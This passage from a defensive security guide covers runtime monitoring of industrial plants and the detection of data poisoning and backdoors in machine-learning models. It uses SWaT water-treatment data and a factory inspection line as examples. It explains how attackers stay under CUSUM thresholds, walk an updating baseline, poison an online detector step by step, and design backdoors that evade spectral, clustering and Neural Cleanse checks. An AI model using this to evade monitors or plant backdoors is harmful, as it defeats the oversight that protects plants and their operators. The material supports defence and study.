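The simplest physical checks are limits. A range limit rejects a tank level below zero or above the rim, and a rate limit rejects a level that jumps half a metre in a second. *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an overview of runtime monitoring, recommends running such preprogrammed checks alongside learned detectors. They take almost no computing power and catch broken sensors and crude attacks, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them.

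An invariant is a relation between readings that must hold whenever the plant works normally. For a tank with straight sides, the change in the amount of water must equal the flow in minus the flow out:

A × ΔL = (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt

Here A is the area of the tank's base, ΔL is the change in level, Q_in and Q_out are the flows, and Δt is the time between readings. Suppose A is 2 square metres, Q_in is 3.6 cubic metres an hour and Q_out is 1.8. In five seconds the tank gains 2.5 litres, so the level should rise by 1.25 mm. If the level sensor reports a rise of only 0.25 mm, the residual is −1 mm. No range or rate limit would catch this, because each reading is normal by itself.

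Other invariants connect pumps and valves to flows. A pump should pass roughly its usual flow when running and none when stopped. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a test in which a dosing pump switched on although no water was flowing through that stage of the plant. A rule that compares the pump's state with the flow meter's reading would catch this at once.

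Engineers can write invariants from the plant's drawings, but this is slow. Nijsse and colleagues extract them from records of normal operation. Their software fits each tank's level changes to the flow readings and keeps an equation if it explains at least 60 per cent of the variation. To allow for meter noise, they set each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that 99.9 per cent of normal rows stay below. The rules for pumps and valves exclude the moments of switching, when flows briefly don't match.

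For processes without such a simple equation, engineers can fit a larger model and use its residuals in the same way. A model that predicts a sensor's next value only from its past values will follow an attacker's false readings, because each false reading becomes an input to the next prediction. Urbina and colleagues compared such models with ones that also use the commands sent to equipment such as pumps and valves. In their power grid simulation, the models that used commands were about ten times better at limiting an undetected attacker's effect. Attackers can also target learned models directly, which a later section covers.

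### What invariants catch on the SWaT test bed

Most tests of these methods use data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw-water storage through filtration to reverse osmosis. The main dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days when researchers carried out 36 attacks. *SRLR* (2025), which tries to recover a controller's logic from plant data, reports that the dataset includes 51 sensors and actuators and that about 12 per cent of the test samples are under attack.

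Two of the attacks show how invariants work. In one, the attackers lowered a tank's level reading by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, so the readings violated the tank balance. In the other, they turned off a pump, but a standby pump kept the water moving, so the flow no longer matched the first pump's state.

Many other attacks break no rule. Nijsse and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Geumhwan Cho in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The rest affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. The rules Nijsse and colleagues wrote did about as well at first, and better after they added more rules.

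In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) report much higher figures. They use a large language model to propose relations between sensors from the plant's documents. A statistical test on recorded data then removes the relations that don't hold, including any the model made up. To detect attacks, the software fits each remaining relation over a sliding window of recent data and raises an alert when the fit suddenly gets worse.

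| Method | SWaT attacks caught | WADI attacks caught | Errors on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined invariants in Cho's audit | 13 to 16 of 36 | – | – |
| Nijsse and colleagues, 5 rules | 12 of 35 | – | 0.21% of rows |
| Nijsse and colleagues, 9 rules | 20 of 35 | – | 0.36% of rows |
| Nijsse and colleagues, 7 rules | – | 3 of 14 | 0.14% of rows |
| Abshari and colleagues | 29 of 36 | 13 of 15 | No false alarms |

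WADI is a related test bed for water distribution. Nijsse and colleagues count one fewer attack on each test bed because they treat each unbroken run of attack data as a single attack.

The table doesn't show which method is best, because the researchers counted caught attacks differently. Nijsse and colleagues count an attack as caught if more than 1 per cent of its rows break a rule, which suits a check on stored data. If the nine rules were used for live alerts, with one row recorded every five seconds, they would flag about 62 normal rows a day. Nijsse and colleagues also chose the nine-rule setting after the five rules had missed a ten-hour attack, so the count of 20 caught attacks is partly fitted to the test.

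The result for *INVARLLM* is a count of attacks, so it doesn't show how soon each alert came. A method that looks for a sudden worsening of fit may also do badly against an attack that builds up slowly. SWaT is one of the most widely studied test beds, so the language model may have learned about it in training. Results will probably be worse at a plant with poorer documents and no published studies.

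All these methods are limited by what the plant meters. The miner found no reliable tank balance on WADI, because the water that consumers draw isn't metered. On a test bed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found so little that its check accepted all data. Chemical sensors are also a problem because they drift. Between SWaT's normal and attack recordings, their readings shifted by up to 18 times their normal spread as reagents ran out and probes got dirty. Nijsse and colleagues left these sensors out, but an attacker who wants to change the chemical dosing would falsify them.

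### Using invariants to admit training data

The same rules can check data before training. Nijsse and colleagues tested this for a group of plants that train a shared intrusion detector without showing one another their readings. The check admits a batch if at most 1 per cent of its rows break a rule.

The check worked well against fabricated data. The researchers shifted the pump and valve states in genuine records by five minutes, which leaves every sensor's own statistics unchanged. On average, between 28 and 97 per cent of rows then broke a rule, depending on the dataset and rules. The check rejected none of the 25 genuine portions of data. The worst had 0.51 per cent of rows in violation, so a limit of 0.5 per cent would have rejected it.

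The nine-rule check did less well against an adaptive attacker. In the main test, three of ten simulated plants trained on recorded attacks labelled as normal, so that the shared detector would learn to ignore them. The check admitted only 3 of these plants' 60 batches, but 38 when the attackers adjusted the readings to satisfy the rules. The adjustment also distorted the data and weakened the poisoning. Across five ways of combining the plants' updates, the check and the adjustment together prevented 78 per cent of the loss in recall on the targeted attacks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 97 per cent.

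In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour. An ordinary range limit would reject that reading, so a plant that uses invariants should keep its range limits too. An attacker who knew the limits could also stay within them, but would have less room to adjust the other readings.

Invariants also can't detect when genuine readings are in the wrong order. When the researchers cut normal data into twelve pieces and rearranged them, at most 0.36 per cent of rows broke a rule on average, because the readings were physically inconsistent only at the joins. Signed timestamps and sequence numbers would easily reveal the reordering. An attacker could also replay last month's calm readings without breaking any invariant, but would have to reuse their old timestamps.

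Finally, the check has to cover the data that the training run uses. Nijsse and colleagues built a cryptographic proof that lets a plant show that a random sample of rows meets the rules without revealing the rows. But nothing ties the proof to the training, so a dishonest plant could prove that one batch is sound and train on another. The plant with the inspection line controls its own training, so it can avoid this problem by having the training program check the hashes of the files it loads and stop if one doesn't match.

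### Adding up small residuals

A rule that compares each residual with a threshold treats every reading separately. An attacker can stay just below the threshold for hours, and the false readings can add up to a large error. The cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − d)

The total S starts at zero. At each step, the test adds the size of the residual r and subtracts an allowance d for normal noise. S can't fall below zero, so small residuals during a long quiet period can't offset large ones during a later attack. When S exceeds a threshold h, the test raises an alert and resets S to zero.

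With d = 0.5, h = 5 and residuals in millimetres of tank level, a constant residual of 0.7 adds 0.2 to S at each step. S equals the threshold of 5 after 25 steps and exceeds it at step 26, which triggers the alert. A constant residual of 0.5 adds nothing, so it never triggers an alert.

| Constant residual (mm) | Added to S each step | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Step 51 |
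| 0.7 | 0.2 | Step 26 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | Step 6 |
| 6.0 | 5.5 | Step 1 |

A single odd reading usually does no harm. A residual of 3 raises S to 2.5, and if the residuals then go back to 0.2, S returns to zero within nine steps.

The allowance d has to be larger than the average size of a residual in normal operation, or S will climb without any attack. If residuals follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a plant that measures residuals in standard deviations would get constant false alarms with d = 0.5.

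OPA evaluates each record separately and keeps no running total, so the detector has to compute S and put it in the record. The detector should also save S to disk. Otherwise an attacker could reset S to zero by restarting the detector.

### Harm possible without an alert

Recall is a poor measure of such a test, because an adaptive attacker can always stay below the threshold, which makes recall zero for every detector. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how much damage the attacker can do before an alert. They assume the attacker knows the process model, the test and its threshold, and designs a new attack whenever the plant changes the threshold.

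In the cumulative-sum test, S after n steps is at least the sum of all the residuals minus n × d. To avoid an alert, the attacker has to keep S at or below h, so the residuals can add up to at most h + n × d.

Suppose the cumulative sum test runs once a minute with the values above, and the model predicts each level from the last reported one. The attacker can then falsify the level by at most 5 + 60 × 0.5 = 35 mm in an hour. With a separate threshold of 3 mm on each reading, the limit would be 60 × 3 = 180 mm. If the tank overflows 300 mm above the level at which the controller closes the inlet, the attacker needs 100 minutes with the simple threshold and almost ten hours with the cumulative sum. Neither test stops the attack, but the cumulative sum leaves more time for someone to notice it by other means.

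That comparison is unfair if one test raises many more false alarms, so Urbina and colleagues plot the harm against the average time between false alarms. They prefer this to the false positive rate because staff can judge their workload directly from "one false alarm every three hours". A rate of 0.1 per cent could mean one alert a week or hundreds a day, depending on how often the test makes a decision. To draw the curve, engineers run normal records through the test at several thresholds, count the false alarms, and work out the worst undetected attack for each threshold.

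On SWaT's tank, the cumulative sum did clearly better than single-reading thresholds. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes. With single-reading thresholds, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative-sum threshold prevented a spill with 170 minutes between false alarms, which is still more than eight a day from one tank. The 170-minute interval is a rough estimate, since eight hours of normal data would contain only about three false alarms.

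The results for acidity were worse. A simple linear model with the cumulative-sum test had caught every attack that didn't adapt to it. When the attacker did adapt, even a more detailed linear model let the water's pH fall below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes, in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to a little over five minutes.

Attacks on pumps and valves are harder to hide than false sensor readings because the attacker has to predict how the process will respond, and any error may raise an alert. An attacker who controls a sensor can choose the exact value that keeps S below h.

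### Cross-checks with independent sensors

If every threshold allows too much harm or raises too many false alarms, the plant needs another source of information. Urbina and colleagues searched recorded traffic from a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers for signals that rise and fall together, and found a pair with a correlation of 0.9996. A model that used both signals greatly reduced how far an attacker could falsify readings undetected, compared with a model of one signal alone, provided the attacker had compromised only one of them.

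Two closely related signals aren't independent if they pass through the same controller, because an intruder who can write to its memory can change both. A useful second sensor has its own wiring and controller, and preferably measures something physically different. At the water plant, a float switch near the rim of the tank could close the inlet directly, which would stop an overflow even if the level sensor, the historian and the learned model were all wrong.

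The plant could test some of the parts on the inspection line with an eddy-current probe, which finds cracks by their effect on a magnetic field. The probe can detect a crack that a supplier has hidden from the camera with paint. The plant could also compare the probe's results with the operators' labels to find some labels that were false when the operators entered them.

When two sensors disagree, the plant can tell that something is wrong, but not which sensor to believe. With three, it can go with the majority as long as the attacker controls only one. Another method, listed on the online research archive CPS-VO, recognises individual sensors from the noise in their residuals, with over 90 per cent accuracy on SWaT and WADI. It detected a class of attacks designed to evade statistical tests, because the false readings lacked the right noise. An attacker who makes small changes to genuine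 readings might keep more of that noise.

An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can defeat all the physical checks. The attacker can make the sensors report exactly what the model predicts while the pumps do something else, so the residuals stay near zero. Urbina and colleagues accept this as a limit of the whole approach. For a slow process such as a filling tank, a worker can still measure the level by hand.

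## Detecting poisoning before and after retraining

Hashes and sealed statistics can't reveal a label that was already false when the plant recorded it. To find such poison among the inspection line's 9,000 new labelled photographs a month, engineers have to check the new data, then the model trained on it, and finally the model's behaviour on the belt. Some poison can be detected only after a network has trained on it, so the later checks are needed even when the earlier ones find nothing.

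### Checking new photographs and labels

An outlier filter scores each training example by how unusual it is and discards those with the highest scores. In a simple version, engineers describe each photograph of a part by a list of numbers, called features, and average the lists for all photographs labelled "good". They measure how far each "good" photograph is from that average, do the same for "defective", and discard the furthest 5 per cent of each class. Other filters score an example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour or by a model's error on it. All these filters rely on the assumption that poisoned examples have to look unusual to change the model much.

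A 5 per cent cut would remove 450 of the month's photographs even if nobody had poisoned any. Many of them would probably show rare cracks, which are the most important for training the model. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, warns about losing rare but valid examples. It suggests two thresholds, one for removing extreme examples and a lower one for sending examples to a person for review. A second inspector who spent half a minute on each photograph could check all 450 in under four hours.

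A nearest-neighbour label check compares each photograph's label with the labels of perhaps the ten most similar photographs, and flags it if most of the ten have the other label. A cracked part marked "good" should stand out among cracked parts marked "defective". *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that multiplied the error by 2.8 to 6 on three standard datasets by carefully choosing which labels to flip.

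The check can fail on rare defects. If the month's photographs include twelve of a crack beside a bolt hole and an attacker labels nine of them "good", the three correct labels will look wrong. Including earlier months' photographs among the possible neighbours makes this attack harder.

Some poisoned images have correct labels. The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a good part so that its features inside the network resemble those of a particular defective part, and leaves the label as "good". A person reviewing the photograph would agree with the label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that runs the neighbour check on features from inside a trained network, where the altered photograph is close to photographs of defective parts but its label differs from theirs.

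Engineers can also test whether an example reduces accuracy, a method OWASP calls "Reject on Negative Impact". They train one model with the example and one without it, test both on images with trusted labels, and reject the example if it makes the model worse. Testing all 9,000 labels this way would take thousands of training runs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) considered such methods infeasible for deep neural networks and pointed out that the methods also miss backdoors, for the same reason that ordinary acceptance tests do.

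Leaving out one source at a time is more practical. If the line has twelve operators, engineers would need twelve extra training runs to check whether any one operator's labels reduce accuracy. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen poison in small language models, so a suspect batch may look harmless when engineers test it alone.

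### Poison designed to pass the filters

Outlier filters work much better against attackers who do not plan for them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which removed 5 per cent of every class. The filters stopped the existing attacks. The researchers then designed three new attacks, assuming that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

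The attacks put many poisoned examples in almost the same place, so each has close neighbours and a filter that looks for isolated points doesn't flag it. They also search only for positions within the limits of filters that measure distance from the class average. Two of the attacks first choose a faulty model that fits the training data well but does badly on the test set, then look for poison that would make training produce a similar one. One of these reached 17 per cent error on a spam dataset in 27 seconds, while the attack that didn't use a faulty model took nearly five hours.

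With 3 per cent poison, a linear spam filter's error rose from 3 to 24 per cent, even with the most effective of the five defences. Error rose from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews and from 1 to 8 per cent on images of dogs and fish. The attacks had no appreciable effect on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens.

The digit result agrees with earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues, who proved that two of the filters limit what any attacker can do to that dataset with a small amount of poison. How well a filter protects a model therefore depends on the data. Koh and colleagues also found that the distance filter was essential because without it an attacker could change the model as much as they liked. Their attackers also had unusually complete knowledge. When the defender used a different training algorithm or error measure from the one the attacker expected, the filter that removes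 badly fitted examples hindered all three attacks.

Three false labels a day would poison 1 per cent of the inspection line's new training images. Poisoning the same share of the spam filter's training data raised its error to 13 per cent, but those attackers could choose everything about an example, whereas an operator can choose only the label. Someone who can also write to the image store is much more dangerous, so the plant should not let labelling accounts write to it.

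### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

A backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it often changes the activations, the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers. The network may output "good" for both a cracked part with a blue dot and a part that is actually good, but compute different activations for each. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods that look for this difference.

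Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations of every example with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((activations − average) · v)², so that examples far out along v score highest.
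5. Remove the highest scorers and train again from scratch.

The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and removes 1.5 times that number from every class. If the limit for the inspection line is set at 90, the method will remove 135 photographs from each of the line's two classes every month, including months without an attack.

The poisoned examples must also be far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. That is a distance of about 11σ when the share is 5 per cent and about 24σ when it is 1 per cent. The method may still work at smaller distances, but rarer poison has to be farther from the clean examples.

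In the original tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to plant a backdoor that worked over 90 per cent of the time. After removal and retraining, errors on pictures with the trigger were within 1 per cent of a clean network's.

Activation clustering, proposed by Chen and colleagues in the same year, compresses the activations of the last hidden layer to fewer dimensions and splits each class into two groups of similar examples. Because it always produces two groups, even for clean data, the groups need a further check. The quickest is to compare their sizes, since clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a small group suggested poison. Engineers can also remove a group, retrain and see how the new model labels it. If the new model classifies a group of parts labeled "good" as defective, those labels were probably false.

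Chen and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method almost always put over 99 per cent of the poisoned examples in a different group from the genuine ones. It needs no trusted data, but it assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class. A person can also check the suspicious group, for example by looking at an average image of it, which might show the blue dot at once. The explanation methods covered in a later section might also reveal the dot.

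Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. This patch should be large for an ordinary class but only about the size of the trigger for a class with a backdoor, so the software flags any class whose patch is far smaller than the typical one.

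The usual version of this test can't work on the inspection model, which has only two classes. The software measures how far each patch size is from the median, but the median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and neither can be an outlier. Engineers could compare the patch for "good" with the one from an earlier model they trust, but they would have to set their own threshold.

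### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that the detectors' results depend heavily on how much of the target class is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted a white square in chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 images and trained five networks at each level of poisoning. The ranking score in the table is the chance that spectral signatures rank a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

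| Images | Poison in whole dataset | Poison in target class | Spectral ranking score | Clustering recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

In the last row, the backdoor worked on 97 per cent of attempts and neither method found it. Tamang's software ignores a cluster that holds more than 35 per cent of its class, which is probably why clustering missed the backdoor. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the scoring formula may be the reason. If half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. The groups then differ only in which side of the average they are on, and squaring the distance removes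 that difference.

Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, it flagged 3.0 per cent of the pictures in one run, 3.5 per cent in another and none in the other three. At those rates, about 300 clean photographs from the inspection line would sometimes need review, depending on the random starting point of the training run.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, report a much worse result. They tested Neural Cleanse, clustering, spectral signatures, STRIP (which tests inputs to a running model) and a fifth method, all with standard settings, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Only Neural Cleanse found the backdoors. However, they poisoned 10 per cent of each dataset, which is enough to make up about half of the target class in CIFAR-10. An average traffic-sign class is so small that poisoned images would outnumber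 genuine ones by about four to one. The test therefore broke the assumption behind clustering and spectral signatures, and is weak evidence about an attacker with 90 photographs a month.

Pandey and Ye's finding about compression matters more to a factory. Engineers often store a model's parameters as 8-bit whole numbers so that it runs faster on small computers. After this compression, Neural Cleanse needed the same patch size for every class and detected no backdoors, though they still worked over 99 per cent of the time. Pandey and Ye advise checking for backdoors before compressing the model.

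Attackers can also design backdoors that leave weaker traces:

- *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes triggers that work less reliably. Neural Cleanse found the reliable version of the backdoor but couldn't tell the unreliable one from a clean model.
- In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the trigger is a natural feature of the image instead of a patch, and both Neural Cleanse and STRIP missed it.
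- In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures flagged 135 of 800 images, but for most pairs of classes that included none of the 100 poisoned ones.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds that an adaptive attacker can imitate clean activations or spread the trigger's influence across many parts of the network. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual spectral signature settings were not the best ones in over two thirds of attack scenarios on models that process program code. Looking at more than ten directions of variation worked better when poison was rare, and looking at three or fewer worked better when it was common. A plant can't know the poison rate in advance, so it would have to try both.

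### Testing inputs to a running model

STRIP looks for the trigger when the attacker uses it. It blends the incoming photograph with perhaps 100 clean ones and runs the model on each blend. The predictions should vary for an ordinary photograph, because the other images change the result, but stay the same if a trigger controls the model.

The software measures this variation with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. For a single blend, H is 0.06 if the model gives "good" a probability of 99 per cent and "defective" 1 per cent, and 0.69 if it gives each 50 per cent. The software averages H over the blends and raises an alert if the average is unusually low.

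At 5 milliseconds a run, 100 blends take half a second, which fits within the 4.3 seconds between parts. But nearly all the line's parts are good, so blending one with 100 others will probably give "good" every time, and the entropy will be low even without a trigger. Engineers could blend each part with known defective ones instead. A clean part's score should then move towards "defective", while a part with a trigger should stay at "good". This version would need its own test on the line.

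STRIP failed on both of Pandey and Ye's datasets, even before compression. It did little better on radio signals in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), where its detection confidence stayed below 54 per cent. The trigger in that attack was distortion from a transmitter's amplifier.

STRIP's main advantage is that it needs only the model's outputs. According to *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), clustering and spectral signatures need access to the model's weights, and Neural Cleanse needs both the weights and gradients, which show how small changes to an input change the output. Clustering and spectral signatures also need the training data, because they inspect training examples. A plant that buys a sealed model from a vendor may therefore have no option but STRIP.

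| Attack | Methods to try | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Nearest-neighbour label check | The attacker mislabels most examples of a rare defect |
| General degradation | Outlier filter, effect of each source on accuracy | The poison stays within the filter's limits |
| Correctly labelled poison | Neighbour check on the network's features | The altered images stay among others with the same label |
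| Backdoor | Spectral signatures, clustering, Neural Cleanse, STRIP | Natural, unreliable or widely spread triggers |

### A baseline that follows the attacker

The water plant may not have a separate retraining day. Suppose its monitor keeps a baseline b for one sensor and updates it after each reading x:

b becomes 0.9b + 0.1x

The monitor raises an alert if the reading x differs from the baseline b by more than 3. Updating b lets the monitor follow drift, but an attacker who controls the sensor can exploit this by always reporting a value 2.9 above the current baseline. Each update then raises b by 0.29 without triggering an alert.

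| Update | Reading, above the original baseline | Baseline after the update | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 0.29 | No |
| 10 | 5.51 | 2.90 | No |
| 35 | 12.76 | 10.15 | No |
| 100 | 31.61 | 29.00 | No |

After 100 updates, the baseline has moved 29 units without an alert. The cumulative sum from the previous section would limit this drift only if its allowance were well below 2.9.

Engineers can detect the change with a fixed reference set. They save readings from a period they trust, store them where the monitor can't update them, and regularly run them through the monitor's current version. After 11 updates, the baseline is 3.19 above its starting point, and an ordinary saved reading triggers an alert. The set should also include readings that the monitor must always flag, such as one 20 units above normal if that level is dangerous. The monitor stops flagging that reading after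 59 updates.

Ordinary drift will eventually trigger alerts on the saved readings too. The plant could allow the baseline to move 10 units before requiring an investigation, which would catch this attacker at update 35. A person should then compare the sensor with an independent measurement before approving a new reference set, because the attacker can also shift the reference set if the software refreshes it automatically.

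### Poisoning a detector that learns online

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) showed that neural networks have the same weakness. Its detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well, so large reconstruction errors suggest an attack. It was retrained periodically on new readings, excluding any that had raised an alert.

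The attacker in the study controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The controller and the detector received the same false value. The attacker wanted the detector to accept a particular attack later, such as reporting a low tank level while the tank overflowed, without raising alerts on the poisoned data or on normal data.

The simpler of the study's two methods starts with a normal signal and moves it partway towards the planned attack. If the detector raises an alert, the attacker tries a smaller step. If not, the false signal goes into the training data, the detector retrains, and the next step starts from that signal. The other method works backwards through the training calculation to find which change to the poison would help the later attack most.

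Kravchik and colleagues tested both on seven attacks from the SWaT water-treatment dataset, all involving false tank levels. They had no access to the plant, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal recordings. They modelled only the three or four signals closest to each attack, and varied the number of consecutive readings fed to the network at once.

| Readings examined at once | Attacks that passed after stepwise poisoning | Poisoned signals needed | Attacks that passed with the other method |
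|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 |

The attack that resisted stepwise poisoning at the longer settings was the slowly falling level reading from the previous section. That reading violates the tank balance, so physical rules would add protection that doesn't depend on the network's training.

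One of the study's three proposed defences is a lower alert threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. The main tests used thresholds of 0.2 or 0.1 on readings scaled to a range of 1, but on SWaT the threshold could go down to 0.05 without false alarms. Another defence, examining more readings at once, also helped and reduced the detector's F1 score, a measure of how accurately it detects attacks, by only 2 to 4 per cent.

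The third defence runs two detectors that examine different numbers of readings, and either can raise an alert. On artificial wave signals, the attacker needed 62 poisoned signals to get past the pair, compared with 8 and 5 when each detector ran alone. The result is promising, but Kravchik and colleagues didn't test the pair on SWaT.

The attacks would be harder to carry out at a working plant because the attacker would know less, normal drift could undo some of the poisoning, and calculating each step took 28 to 84 seconds even on a small set of signals. These obstacles don't protect against a patient attacker, so the plant still needs the fixed reference set.

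### A release check for the monthly model

The inspection line has an advantage over the water plant because its engineers can examine each new model before it replaces the old one. They should start checking before training, by limiting how much of the data any one source can supply. Twelve operators who share the work equally would each provide about 8 per cent of the labels, so a limit of 15 per cent lets some label more while others are on holiday. The limit should apply to each type of defect as well as to the total, because someone who supplies 1 per cent of all labels could still supply every label for cracks beside a bolt hole.

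Next, the engineers test the new model on a trusted set of photographs kept separate from the monthly labels. Two inspectors could agree on each label, or an eddy-current probe could confirm the cracks. The set needs plenty of examples of each serious defect. If a model finds all the cracks in 300 photographs, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar cracks. With only 30 photographs, a model with a perfect score could still miss nearly 10 per cent.

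The engineers should also run the old and new models on the same day's 20,000 photographs. If the models disagree on 0.5 per cent, the engineers will have 100 photographs to look at, starting with parts that the old model rejected and the new one passes. A group of similar cracks among those parts would be a strong reason to stop the release. The old model can help check the new training labels too. If it was trained before the attack, it should still give a high defect score to a cracked part with a blue dot that someone has labelled "good".

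Comparing each new model only with last month's would repeat the moving-baseline mistake. If each release may lose one percentage point of recall, twelve releases could lose twelve points. The engineers should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed version that they have examined thoroughly.

The policy engine can combine these results in a rule like this one, with example limits:

```rego
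package release

default decision := "keep_previous"

decision := "release" if {
    input.reference_recall > 0
    input.crack_recall >= 0.97
    input.crack_recall >= input.reference_recall - 0.01
    input.largest_source_share > 0
    input.largest_source_share <= 0.15
    input.disagreements_reviewed == true
    input.backdoor_scan_reviewed == true
    input.rollback_tested == true
}
```

`crack_recall` is the share of cracks in the trusted set that the new model finds, and `reference_recall` is the fixed version's recall on the same photographs. The conditions requiring a value above zero catch placeholders. The backdoor scan should use the uncompressed model, but the recall figures should come from the compressed version that will run on the line.

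A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a backdoor, so the plant has to be able to undo a release. The engineers should keep last month's model and data, along with the compression settings and rule version, and practise restoring them all.

Keeping only one previous version of the model isn't enough. If someone started poisoning the training data in March and the engineers notice in June, the April and May models may be affected too. The engineers would have to restore February's model, use the provenance records to remove the suspect labels, and retrain. February's model won't have adapted to changes since then, so operators should hand-check more of the parts it passes until its replacement is ready.

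## Detecting evasion while the model runs

A model that passes every release check can still give a wrong answer if an attacker alters its input. The plant has to detect this while the model runs, often from a single photograph or a few minutes of readings. On the inspection line, it has 4.3 seconds per part.

### How a small change alters an output

Suppose a model f gives an input x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

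f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the input, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three usual ways to measure size. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

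A simple model shows why a faint change can be enough. Suppose the inspection model multiplies the brightness of each of a photograph's million pixels (from 0 to 1) by a weight of +0.0001 or −0.0001, sums the results to get t, and computes the defect score as 1/(1 + e^−t). For a cracked part, t is 2.2, so the score is 0.90.

The attacker now changes every pixel by 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 0.031, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0000031, but a million of them lower it by 3.1. The score falls to 0.28 and the part passes. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the total by only 0.003, because most of the changes would cancel out.

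Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to very small changes in roughly this way.

### Digital, physical and sensor changes

An intruder between the camera and the model can set every pixel exactly, though signed photographs would expose the change.

An attacker who can only alter the part or its surroundings has less control, but checking signatures won't reveal the change. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, cites a survey whose examples include a flashlight that makes a car read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h and a T-shirt print that hides a person from the car's cameras. The T-shirt example is relevant to factories because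 they also use robots that have to see people.

Physical changes don't fit the formula above well. A sticker that covers 1 per cent of the photograph may turn white pixels black, so the change is small by L0 but very large by L∞. A detector designed to find faint noise across a whole image may miss it.

To avoid detection, false sensor readings have to satisfy the plant's range limits, rate limits and invariants. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes two more practical difficulties for the attacker, who usually controls only some of the sensors, and has to compute each false value before the next reading is due.

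### Simplifying the input and comparing the outputs

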